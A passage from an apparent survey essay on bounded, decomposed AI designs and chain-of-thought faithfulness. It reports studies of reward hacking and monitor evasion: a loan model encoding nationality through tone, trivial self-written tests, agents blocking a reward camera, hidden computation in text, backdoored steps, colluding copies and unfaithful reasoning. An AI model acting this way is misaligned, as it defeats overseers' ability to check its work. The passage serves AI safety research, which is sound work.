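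By Sheffield and colleagues' rule, DiffusionGemma is deep regardless of these experiments, because the blends are not tokens that got their meanings in early training. That may be too strict for this model. But a developer has a commercial interest in finding that its model meets its own limit, so a rule that leaves less room for argument seems better. The rule can also be too lenient. It would count a diffusion model that passed on only tokens as shallow, even though Sheffield and colleagues suspect that such a model's reasoning would be harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought.

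### What the bounds leave open

These figures are upper bounds on how long an unwritten computation could be. A low bound can rule out long unwritten reasoning, but a high bound is not evidence that it happens. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has an unusually high depth because of a routine that repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers. The routine adds 12,200 steps but uses nothing the model has learned, so those steps can't involve scheming. Sheffield and colleagues regard its effect on the total as a flaw in their definition.

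A low bound also rules out less than it seems to, because a task that takes a person many steps may take a network only a few. The model may remember the answer or find a parallel method. Li, Liu and colleagues found that a single layer could check whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones, a task that seems to require counting along the string. According to He and colleagues, a problem with no shallow solution that works every time may still have one that works in almost every case. An overseer who expects the model to write out its reasoning on such a problem could be wrong nearly every time.

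The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow, but they don't give the input length at which a particular network must start writing out its steps. In He and colleagues' experiments, that length increased with the number of layers. Training can also teach a model to do in one run several steps it used to write out, without adding layers. So two networks with the same bound may differ a lot in what they can do without writing, and only measurement can show how much.

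An AI system can also do harm with little reasoning. An agent with permission to delete a hospital's records could do so after one bad inference. Korbak and colleagues expect more such cases as people trust AI systems with higher-stakes tasks. Sheffield and colleagues agree that shallow systems can do damage, but argue that the plans they fear most, such as secretly running a rogue copy of a model inside a company, probably need long chains of reasoning. If they are right, limiting reasoning depth would help more against deliberate plots than against mistakes. But a model could still work out a plot in text that disguises it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that transformers can hide computation in normal-looking text, and they expect that training a model to do this would eventually work.

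### What a depth limit would add to a bounded design

A depth limit would give claim 2 a number that builders of an assembled system can calculate and inspectors can check. By Sheffield and colleagues' measure, models that communicate only in ordinary text are together no deeper than the deepest of them. Three components of depth 2,000 in a row would therefore have a total depth of 2,000 if they exchanged only text, but it could reach 6,000 if they passed their internal states to one another. The limit would have to cover the connections and any lasting memory as well as the components, and fix the number of loops.

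Such a limit would not keep the system's abilities within a human range. Li, Liu and colleagues' theorem implies that even a shallow transformer can carry out enormous computations if it writes enough steps, so a shallow system could still be superhuman. Claim 4 would therefore need separate support. Depth also doesn't measure how much work is done in parallel, and a large group of models could do a great deal of unreadable work that way. Sheffield and colleagues suggest tracking the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

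Nobody knows what depth would be safe. A builder could start from a network that fails a chosen set of tasks when it can't write out its reasoning, and allow no component to be deeper than that network. But a component of the same depth might pass after better training, so the builder would have to repeat the test on each new version. The depth limit would still help by ruling out the largest jumps in unwritten reasoning before the model is trained.

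Outsiders can't calculate the opaque serial depth of a system whose architecture is secret. Redwood Research has proposed that companies publish how they would identify designs that allow much more unwritten reasoning, using opaque serial depth as the baseline measure. Companies would also say in advance what test results would persuade them that such a design was still monitorable, and how they would trade monitorability against performance.

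## Systems built from separate steps

A depth limit restricts how much one component can work out without writing it down. A builder would still need to know whether many such components can do difficult work together, and whether their combined work is safe when each part looks harmless, as claim 3 requires. The most direct evidence on both questions comes from systems in which each person or model sees only part of the task and passes on only its answer.

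### Many limited workers

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a thought experiment called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person named Hugh has to answer a question and can put smaller questions to a machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine, so Hugh is consulting copies of himself, who consult further copies. If each copy asks ten questions and the questioning stops five levels down, the tree contains 111,111 Hughs, each doing only ordinary human thinking.

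Christiano offered HCH as a way to define a person's considered judgement. In a buildable version, a model predicts what Hugh would say. Such a system can't be more capable than that model, and Christiano did not know whether it would be as capable. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) how to train one. A model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then does larger tasks by handing pieces to that model. A second model learns to imitate the two working together, and the cycle repeats. This method, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), eventually produces a single network that imitates the whole tree. The network need not write out the tree's steps, so IDA can lose the separate, readable parts that cognitive emulation would keep.

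Both approaches rely on the decomposition hypothesis, which holds that people can split hard tasks into pieces small enough for someone with little time and background. Ought (2020) studied this idea as factored cognition, and Conjecture lists Ought and, to a certain degree, Christiano among those who had proposed similar ideas. Some tasks clearly split well. For example, a hundred people could count the words in a library by taking a few shelves each. But judging whether a novel's ending works seems to require someone who has read the novel. If most valuable work is like that, a bounded system will either do it badly or need one component big enough to do nearly all of it, which would be the kind of opaque system the designers wanted to avoid.

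### Whether good parts make a good whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, objected to Christiano's plan in 2018. He used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules, and the room as a whole replies fluently. The person's ignorance of Chinese doesn't carry over to the room, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect the person's good intentions to carry over either. If kind people each operate one part of a computer and nobody sees what the program is for, their kindness can't influence what it does. Letting them depart from the rules wouldn't help much, because they wouldn't know when to do so.

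Yudkowsky's example was a system of workers who each exist for a day. They start with arithmetic and can reach algebra by evening. If the system invents an advanced method for training neural networks that takes calculus to understand, the understanding must lie in the system and not in any worker. No worker can then judge whether the system is using the method for good or harmful ends.

Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, but said his argument didn't depend on it. In his view, harmful aims come from specific optimisation pressures, such as training a system to win approval. He wanted to start with weak agents free of such pressures and combine them in ways that added ability without adding pressure. He accepted that well-meaning workers could still together carry out a harmful search, and that the plan would then have made no progress. He thought the underlying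 disagreement was about how far people can decompose thinking, and he hoped experiments on simple tasks would resolve it.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that it is much easier to check that a component does its job than to check that it does nothing else. An overseer can run a program and confirm that it solves Rubik's Cubes. The same program might also manipulate the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals, and checking its solutions would not reveal this. Christiano proposed using a smarter overseer with some insight into the weaker system's thinking. He considered this a hard problem and said he would largely give up on the approach if someone convinced him the problem was impossible.

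The objection about missing oversight applies less to a fixed series of steps than to HCH. Whoever designs a review of medical studies knows why each step is there and can review the whole process. In HCH, each worker decides how to split up a question, and nobody sees the full tree. Claim 3 is therefore easier to defend when people lay out the steps in advance, but such a system can do only tasks that somebody already knows how to split up.

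### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate is a related way of checking work that is too long for a person to read. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides who wins. In the recursive version, one debater splits its case into subclaims and the other picks one to challenge. They repeat this until they reach a subclaim simple enough to judge directly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that following only the challenged subclaims matters because an argument short enough for an AI to check may be too long in human-readable form for any AI to write out in full.

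In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described testing debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems, but found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They had no remedy for these "obfuscated arguments" and thought they might be an important limit on both debate and IDA.

Prime numbers provide an example. Suppose x is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater says that x is prime, divides the numbers below x into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of those claims is false, but neither can tell which. When the honest debater challenges a range, the dishonest one divides it into ten smaller ranges. If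 only one range in ten contains a factor each time, the honest debater has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing correctly through five rounds.

A reviewer of an assembled system could face the same difficulty. The conclusion might look wrong even though every step looks plausible, so the reviewer would have no particular step to reject. A reviewer who approved the steps one at a time would then let the false conclusion through.

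### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and a human judges the last one. Alice's reward increases with the error in Bob's estimates, but only if she named the direction of the error correctly.

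Suppose Alice offers 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can find it. Bob can say that each subclaim is 99% likely to be true but that one is certainly false, so her conclusion fails. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. Alice therefore loses if she can't find a mistake in Bob's probabilities, whereas under the old rules Bob lost if he couldn't find the flaw.

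Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob who prevents her from gaining on average by lying and needs only moderately more computation than she does. They also prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob, however powerful, but only under two further assumptions. She must be able to answer every subquestion she raises, and her way of splitting the problem must be stable. A split is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

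For example, suppose two thirds of the published studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would need serious flaws to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. But in a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100, since a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to make failure certain. The protocol may reject a correct argument that is this sensitive to errors in its parts. Rejecting it is safe, but a bounded system would lose some useful work. Evidence reviews therefore suit this kind of checking better than long chains of deduction, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a form that a computer can check.

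Several other conditions limit what the theorem offers a builder:

- The size of Bob's computation grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so each split has to be small.
- The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would still have to find him.
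- The guarantee concerns average rewards over many questions, so the judge may still pick the wrong side on a particular question.
- The human judgement at the end has to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem.

An earlier preprint also had a mistake in the main theorem, caused by its definition of stability, which the July 2026 revision corrects. In theory, the result answers the obfuscation objection for stable problems. The paper reports no experiments with language models, so it doesn't show that trained debaters would behave as the proof requires.

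### People and models that saw one piece each

Ought tried step-by-step checking with people. It created short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, and showed each participant a single step without the review or the other steps. When participants saw a claim with no supporting steps, they did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Accuracy improved when the argument was broken into one or two levels of steps, because some arguments for false claims contained a step that looked implausible by itself.

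This is modest support for claim 3. People with almost no context caught some bad arguments, but participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even though the arguments were short. Ought called its analysis exploratory and acknowledged limitations in its methods. The participants were also looking for false claims. A harmful plan can consist entirely of true statements, so success at this task doesn't show that similar reviewers would catch such a plan.

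In 2023 Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic tested decomposition, in which a language model breaks a question into subquestions, answers each in a fresh context that leaves out the original question, and then combines the answers. The written reasoning was considerably more faithful than an ordinary chain of thought on tests such as cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. This is the expected result if a component can't be influenced by text it never reads. However, the model lost some accuracy, keeping only part of the improvement that a chain of thought gives over answering immediately. Models have changed so much since then that the size of this loss is now mainly of historical interest. The gain in faithfulness is more likely to carry over, because it comes from how the system is built.

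### A million steps without an error

Splitting a task also creates more places where it can go wrong. If every step must be right and each has a 99.9% chance of it, a 1,000-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With a million steps, success is practically impossible.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by checking each step before starting the next. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had failed with more than five or six disks.

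The system handled each move separately, using calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned one move and the resulting position for use in the next step. The system repeated the call at each step until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

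If a single call is right with probability p, and its errors always take the same form, then an answer that needs a lead of k votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of finishing without an error. For p = 99.9%, the formula gives:

| Votes | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One call per step | 37% | Practically zero |
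| Lead of two | 99.9% | 37% |
| Lead of three | Above 99.99% | 99.9% |

A lead of three votes takes only slightly more than three calls per step on average, and the lead a task needs grows only with the logarithm of its length. But voting works this well only on small pieces. A model that gets single steps right 99% of the time would get all the steps of a 1,000-step run right about once in 23,000 attempts, so two matching correct runs would be very rare. This is an argument for small components. An end-to-end system that produces the whole solution in one go has no natural place to take a vote.

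The experiment is strong evidence that decomposition can make a system reliable, but much weaker evidence that it makes a system safe. In this puzzle, the solution is correct whenever every move is correct, whereas many real plans are harmful even when every step is carried out properly.

### When errors are shared or deliberate

The table assumes that calls make mistakes independently. Meyerson and colleagues had some grounds for this. They ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it never got the same step wrong both times. In the full run, though, a few steps were much harder for the model than others for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When the researchers allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding the long and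 badly formatted answers removed some of these shared errors.

Even rare shared errors add up over a long task. Suppose a model gets one step in 1,000 wrong, and in one of every 100 such cases all copies of the model give the same wrong answer. Voting can remove the other 99, but a million-step task would still contain about ten errors that voting could not correct. At a step where the model usually gives a particular wrong answer, extra votes make that answer more likely to win. If the model gives it 60% of the time, it wins 77% of the time when voting stops at a lead of three votes, and 98% of the time when voting stops at a lead of ten.

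A deliberate fault would be even harder to outvote. If somebody trained a model to make a particular wrong move whenever the seventh disk is on the middle peg, every call in that position would return that move. The vote would end after three rounds with complete agreement, so the wrong move would look like one of the most certain in the run.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that running several agents independently on each step makes it much harder for them to collude. That is plausible if the agents would have to communicate, but copies of one model can act together without communicating, because they have the same weights and respond to the same situation in the same way. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using different models or rewording the prompts to make errors less alike, though they used only one model in their experiment. This should help with accidents, but different models that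 learned from much the same text may still share blind spots. Someone choosing components for a bounded system would therefore need to measure how often the components fail on the same inputs, since average accuracy doesn't show this.

### Training that looks one step ahead

Training can also produce steps that look fine separately but work together to cheat. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts an action at step t to increase the total reward from that point to the end:

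r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T).

An early action can therefore earn reward by setting up a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut the sum off after a single step and added an overseer's forecast of how useful the action would be later:

r(t) + approval(t).

A system trained this way can still carry out long plans, but training encourages only the steps that the overseer expects to help. The approach works even when the overseer would not recognise the cheating, because training no longer rewards the early step for what the later one achieves.

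In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model processed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. It then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the system scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise.

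The first step had learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, without mentioning where either came from. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary system's performance fell sharply. The system trained with MONA was unaffected and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

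The second step received only readable text from the first, which seemed to guarantee claim 1 between components, but the text still carried a code because training had rewarded the two steps together. A builder who wants separate steps therefore has to train them separately too. Avoiding the monitor may not have been the reason for the code. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. They suspect it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

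In another experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. An evaluator checked that each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by poor code that passed them. Its measured score was high, but it did badly on tests the researchers had kept back. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better programs. A third experiment used a simple simulated world where an agent earned a reward by pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so they could collect the reward twice, but agents trained with MONA did not.

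These comparisons come close to the fair test described earlier. In the two language-model experiments, both systems started from the same model, received the same supervision, and differed only in how far the reward reached. But each task had just two steps, and the researchers had designed it so that cheating would be rewarded.

The source of the approval also matters. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with the result of passing the rewritten text to a fixed decision-maker. The hidden use of nationality came back because the first step had learned to steer the decision-maker. Approval has to reflect whether the step looks sensible to the overseer, not how well things turned out.

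MONA doesn't prevent cheating within one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that listed the expected answers to its own tests. Steps must therefore be small enough for an overseer to judge. The method also doesn't stop a model from pursuing a bad plan for reasons it acquired elsewhere. And it gives up good but surprising strategies. Farquhar and colleagues cite a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts at the time and later proved brilliant. They think the move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Partly for that reason, they did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

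### What Conjecture built

The most relevant evidence about cognitive emulation would come from Conjecture's own systems. In July 2023, Conjecture wrote that developers would always have a clear overview of such a system's capabilities, and guarantees during use about what it would do and why. The company remained small. *2 Years* (Leahy, 2024) put its staff at 20, up from seven at the start.

By December 2024, Conjecture had released a platform called Tactics. Users write short programs, called tactics, that mix ordinary instructions with requests to a language model, and the platform turns each one into a service that other software can call. In one example from the roadmap, a single line of code asks a model for a random fluffy mammal. Conjecture had also designed a language for writing tactics, CTAC, partly inspired by one that mathematicians use to direct a proof-checking program. Leahy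 and Alfour called CTAC an early proof of concept that was far from complete.

Leahy and Alfour say a person could supervise such a program by reading the code before it runs, watching and pausing it while it runs, and afterwards going through a record of what happened. These are sensible ways to look for a fault, and an end-to-end network has no equivalent of reading the code. But reading the code doesn't show how the language model produces its answer to each request.

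The roadmap addresses that problem with a method called deliberate teaching. Developers would add one piece of knowledge to a model at a time, check how the model had generalised from it, and undo the change if the result was not what they intended. Ideally they would start with an "empty" language model that had learned patterns but no facts. Conjecture considered building one too expensive, so it was trying to predict how existing models generalise when taught new facts or instructions. Leahy and Alfour reported significant progress but gave no results, and they called the research highly speculative. They also wrote that Conjecture had done a fair amount of work on cognitive emulation.

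Their case for safety rests largely on comparisons with ordinary software. In one example, a company writes a recommendation algorithm by hand and somebody adds a line that lowers the ranking of an ethnic minority. A court could find the line and the person who wrote it, whereas a neural network might have the same effect without containing any such line. The comparison supports using ordinary code wherever possible. But in the loan experiment, a system made of two readable steps discriminated by nationality, and an investigator who read the instructions for each step would have found nothing wrong. Tactics does not train its steps together by default, so it may avoid that failure, but somebody would have to test whether it does.

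Conjecture does not appear to have published a safety comparison between a system built this way and an end-to-end model. Its *Tactics* page advertises reliability, oversight and the ability to review every step, and calls the product the foundation of cognitive emulation. The next two articles it listed after the roadmap, both from December 2024, were tutorials on building a simple text-based game and a copy of the web game Infinite Craft. So the company showed that developers could write programs in this style, but not that the programs are safer.

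### Open-ended tasks and harm spread over several steps

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance how to split the task. Radhakrishnan and colleagues let the model choose its own subquestions, but only for questions with known answers. Meyerson and colleagues gave every model call the strategy for solving the puzzle, so they tested carrying out a plan, which they distinguish from having the insight to make one. They also had a more general system multiply large numbers. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the smallest pieces. They call the early results promising, but multiplication has known methods and a single right answer.

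Two good advisers might, for example, divide the task of advising a city on its housing policy into different steps, so a vote that depends on matching answers would not work. The right subquestions might also become clear only after much of the work was done. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important tasks will be hard to decompose. Until someone tries such tasks with a bounded system, success on puzzles and short arguments is little evidence that the decomposition hypothesis holds for the work that companies most want AI to do.

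Even less evidence exists on harm from combining harmless steps. The MONA programming task is the closest case, since every test the model wrote was correct and the harm came from the combination of the tests and the program. But that experiment changed how the model learned and did not measure whether reviewers would notice the problem. MONA also would not stop a malicious user from requesting the steps of a phishing attack one by one.

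Researchers could hide such jobs among ordinary office work and compare reviewers who see single steps with reviewers who see the whole record. The amount of review would matter too. Checking ten steps separately takes ten judgements, but checking every pair and every group of three takes another 165. A reviewer of a large system could not check every combination and would have to guess which were dangerous.

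## Tests of whether written reasoning can be trusted

Reviewing a system's steps, individually or together, is useful only if those steps produced the result, as claim 1 says they do. Researchers test this in ordinary language models by planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it, altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes, or asking pairs of questions whose answers must agree.

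### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a clue that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model first chose B and now chooses C, the clue probably changed its answer. The researchers then read the new chain of thought. They count it as faithful if the model gives the professor's view as a reason, and as unfaithful if the model argues for C from the facts of the question without mentioning the professor.

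In an early test in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions whose correct answers followed a pattern, such as always appearing in the same position. The models tended to follow the pattern on the next question, but their explanations gave other reasons and did not mention it. Those models reasoned in writing only when asked. In 2025, Anthropic tested two models trained to reason before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when hints changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

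Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable models from nine families, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the variation, since two models with 32 billion weights scored 56.3% and 81.0%. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged a hint supposedly taken from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had given the hinted answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

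These faithfulness percentages depend heavily on the hint wording and the grader, so a single percentage means little unless both are reported. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, probably in part because the hints were more explicit and the grader accepted more as an acknowledgement. A second grading method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three language models, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6% and moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first.

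Overseers can also detect more by reading the chain of thought than by reading only the final answer. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only about 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. If a component in an assembled system passed on only its final answer, a downstream reviewer would miss most of these signs.

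*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that leaving out a hint does not by itself make reasoning unfaithful. Calling it unfaithful assumes that a network's computation can be translated cleanly into written steps, but any written account has to leave things out. This is a good reason not to treat 25% as the share of Claude's reasoning that is honest. But even if the omission doesn't count as unfaithful, an overseer who reads the text to find out why the model chose C still gets the wrong explanation.

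### Altering the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested claim 1 more directly by editing a model's written reasoning. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to choose the share of the whole population that has at least four. It multiplied the two figures, wrote 7.2% and chose that option. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning and let the model continue. It wrote 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The edit changed the model's answer even though the question still gave the figure as 24%.

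Researchers also cut the reasoning short and asked for an immediate answer, had another model reword it, or replaced it with rows of dots. Rewording hardly affected accuracy, so the model was probably not relying on information hidden in the exact wording. The dots gave no improvement over answering immediately, so the benefit of reasoning did not come just from running the network for longer.

How much the answer depended on the text varied greatly between tasks. On algebra problems, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On three sets of school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. The model already got 96% of the easiest set right without reasoning, which left little room for reasoning to improve its answers. By the earlier criteria for claim 1, the algebra result supports the claim and the science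 results count against it, although the same model produced both. Greater dependence on the text did not always mean a larger gain in accuracy. On a logic test, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on the text more than in any other task except algebra.

Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues also tested sums of different lengths and found less reliance in larger models and on easier sums. The likely explanation, which still applies to today's far more capable models, is that a model that can do a task without writing out the steps does not need the text. If so, claim 1 will become less true of any fixed task as models improve.

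If an editing test plants a mistake in a model's written reasoning and the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the text, or it may have corrected the mistake while continuing. A changed answer shows that the model used the text, but not that the text contains everything the model used.

### Asking questions that must agree

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to plain questions, without the artificial step of planting hints or editing reasoning. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, in one case by pointing out that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river,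 the model should have said yes, but it said no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those, it argued that places on different continents cannot meaningfully be south of each other. Each argument might pass a quick review, but the second rejects the kind of comparison the first relies on.

The full study tested 15 leading models on 4,834 such pairs, covering subjects such as places, films and books. Each model answered every question ten times. To exclude random slips, Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than on the other, and if the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on similar questions. The share of pairs counted was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lowest was 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning allowance.

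The same Claude model failed to mention three quarters of the hints it had used, so a low score on one test does not predict a low score on another. A model can answer a factual question consistently and still follow a professor's opinion without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Its answers can also be consistent but biased, if the bias affects both versions of a question equally.

The cause of the contradictions is uncertain. The model may settle on "no" and then find an argument for it, or a change in wording may lead it to recall different facts and reason honestly from them to different answers. Arcuschin and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because they could detect some of the bias in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began, though they call this evidence preliminary. More reasoning did not always reduce the contradictions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted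 itself slightly more often when allowed the most reasoning, because on some questions it invented grounds for an answer where, with less reasoning, it had said it lacked the information.

### Correct answers with invalid steps

Arcuschin and colleagues also saw models reach correct answers to hard mathematics problems through steps that the same models, asked separately, classed as illogical. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this can happen, using artificial word problems whose steps a program can check. One problem might ask how many organs the manatees in a salt marsh have. The program has a record of which quantities each quantity in the problem depends on. If a step should add the number of salivary glands to another figure but adds the number of manatees instead, the program rejects the step, even if there are 21 of each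 and the total is right.

The researchers trained small models, with 124 million weights, only on problems with valid solutions of up to 15 operations. On problems of that length, the answers were almost always right and the steps almost always valid. On the hardest test problems, which needed 23 operations, the model got 58% of the answers right, but 31.6% of those correct answers came with invalid steps, so it solved about 40% of the problems validly. More than half of the invalid solutions had correct form and arithmetic, so a reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have approved them.

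In another experiment, the researchers trained models on solutions that belonged to different problems. These models never wrote a valid solution, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar length, including nearly all those with up to four operations. On problems with 15 operations, their accuracy fell to about 20%, not far above the 15% a model could get by always answering zero. The models could evidently solve short problems without help from what they wrote, but not long ones. This fits the theory that a network of fixed depth has to write out long calculations.

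Models trained on lightly scrambled solutions did about as well as those trained on clean ones, even on the long problems, although none of their solutions passed the check. Their text may still have held most of the useful information in garbled form, so failing a strict check does not prove that the text was irrelevant. Puduppully and colleagues do not claim to have measured whether the text recorded the model's internal computation.

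The 31.6% figure comes from a tiny model trained on one artificial task, so it doesn't indicate the rate in leading models. But the training resembles Ought's proposal because the model learned by imitating correct steps and nobody rewarded it for results alone. The steps still became unreliable once the problems were longer than the demonstrations. A developer could run a similar checker on every step and reject the bad ones, but only for tasks where someone can specify in advance what each step should depend on.

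### When the model needs the text

In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues gave the main reply to the hint tests, arguing that most of the hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything, so the chain of thought merely justified an answer already fixed inside the network. When they made a hint usable only through several steps of arithmetic, they no longer found models using it without saying so. On this view, a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful on easy questions and still be very informative on hard ones.

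Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested how well a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can detect everyday influences on its choices. They gave seven reasoning models choices such as which airline to book, then repeated the request with a passing remark, for example that people had criticised one airline's labour practices. Depending on the model, the remark reversed the choice in 31% to 53% of cases. The monitor, a language model told exactly which remark to look for, detected the influence in only 16% of the reversals.

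When the user instead told the model to act on the remark and keep quiet about it, the monitor caught 62% of cases, because the instruction itself tended to appear in the reasoning. Tests built around secret instructions may therefore overstate how much written reasoning reveals when nobody has asked for secrecy. Detection also depended on the task, and when models chose a software library for a programming job, the monitor detected the influence of a casual remark 93% of the time.

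Duzan and Cooper Stickland then broke the remark about the airline into a chain. One company operates the airline under licence, that company hires another for ground handling, and the second company was fined for withholding overtime pay. The chains in the test were longer, and their links were scattered through the prompt. For the remarks that could be rewritten this way, the share of reversals the monitor detected rose from 12% to 51%. The reasoning was much more informative when models needed to write it out, as Emmons and colleagues had argued, but the monitor still missed about half of the reversals. Most models needed to reason in writing once a chain had six links, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed to only at 15. The monitor saw only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning, because Anthropic does not release the full text, so some of their omissions may have come from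 the summaries.

A model may also need written reasoning to reach its answer even though the influence an overseer cares about doesn't depend on the text, like the auditor that writes out a reconciliation but silently chooses which discrepancy to omit. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, looked for such influences when the model Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid conditions. They kept only patient cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning. For each case, they generated hundreds or more chains of thought with a particular detail in the patient's record and as many without it, then compared how often the diagnosis was right. The comparison implied that the patient's sex had influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and that a field called "query on thyroxine"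 had influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either detail to support the diagnosis.

Bürger and colleagues then checked whether these details had affected only the final choice. They took reasoning the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, kept it fixed up to the point where the diagnosis settled, and then added the sex to the record. This produced about 7% of the full effect, and the same procedure produced about 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore came from changes in the written reasoning, as when nationality shifted the tone of the loan applications in the MONA experiment. Bürger and colleagues expect that reasoning would reveal an influence if the model had to work on it over many consecutive runs, but they have not tested this. Their largest model had 31 billion weights, and none of the influences they studied was a form of misbehaviour.

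### OpenAI's monitorability tests

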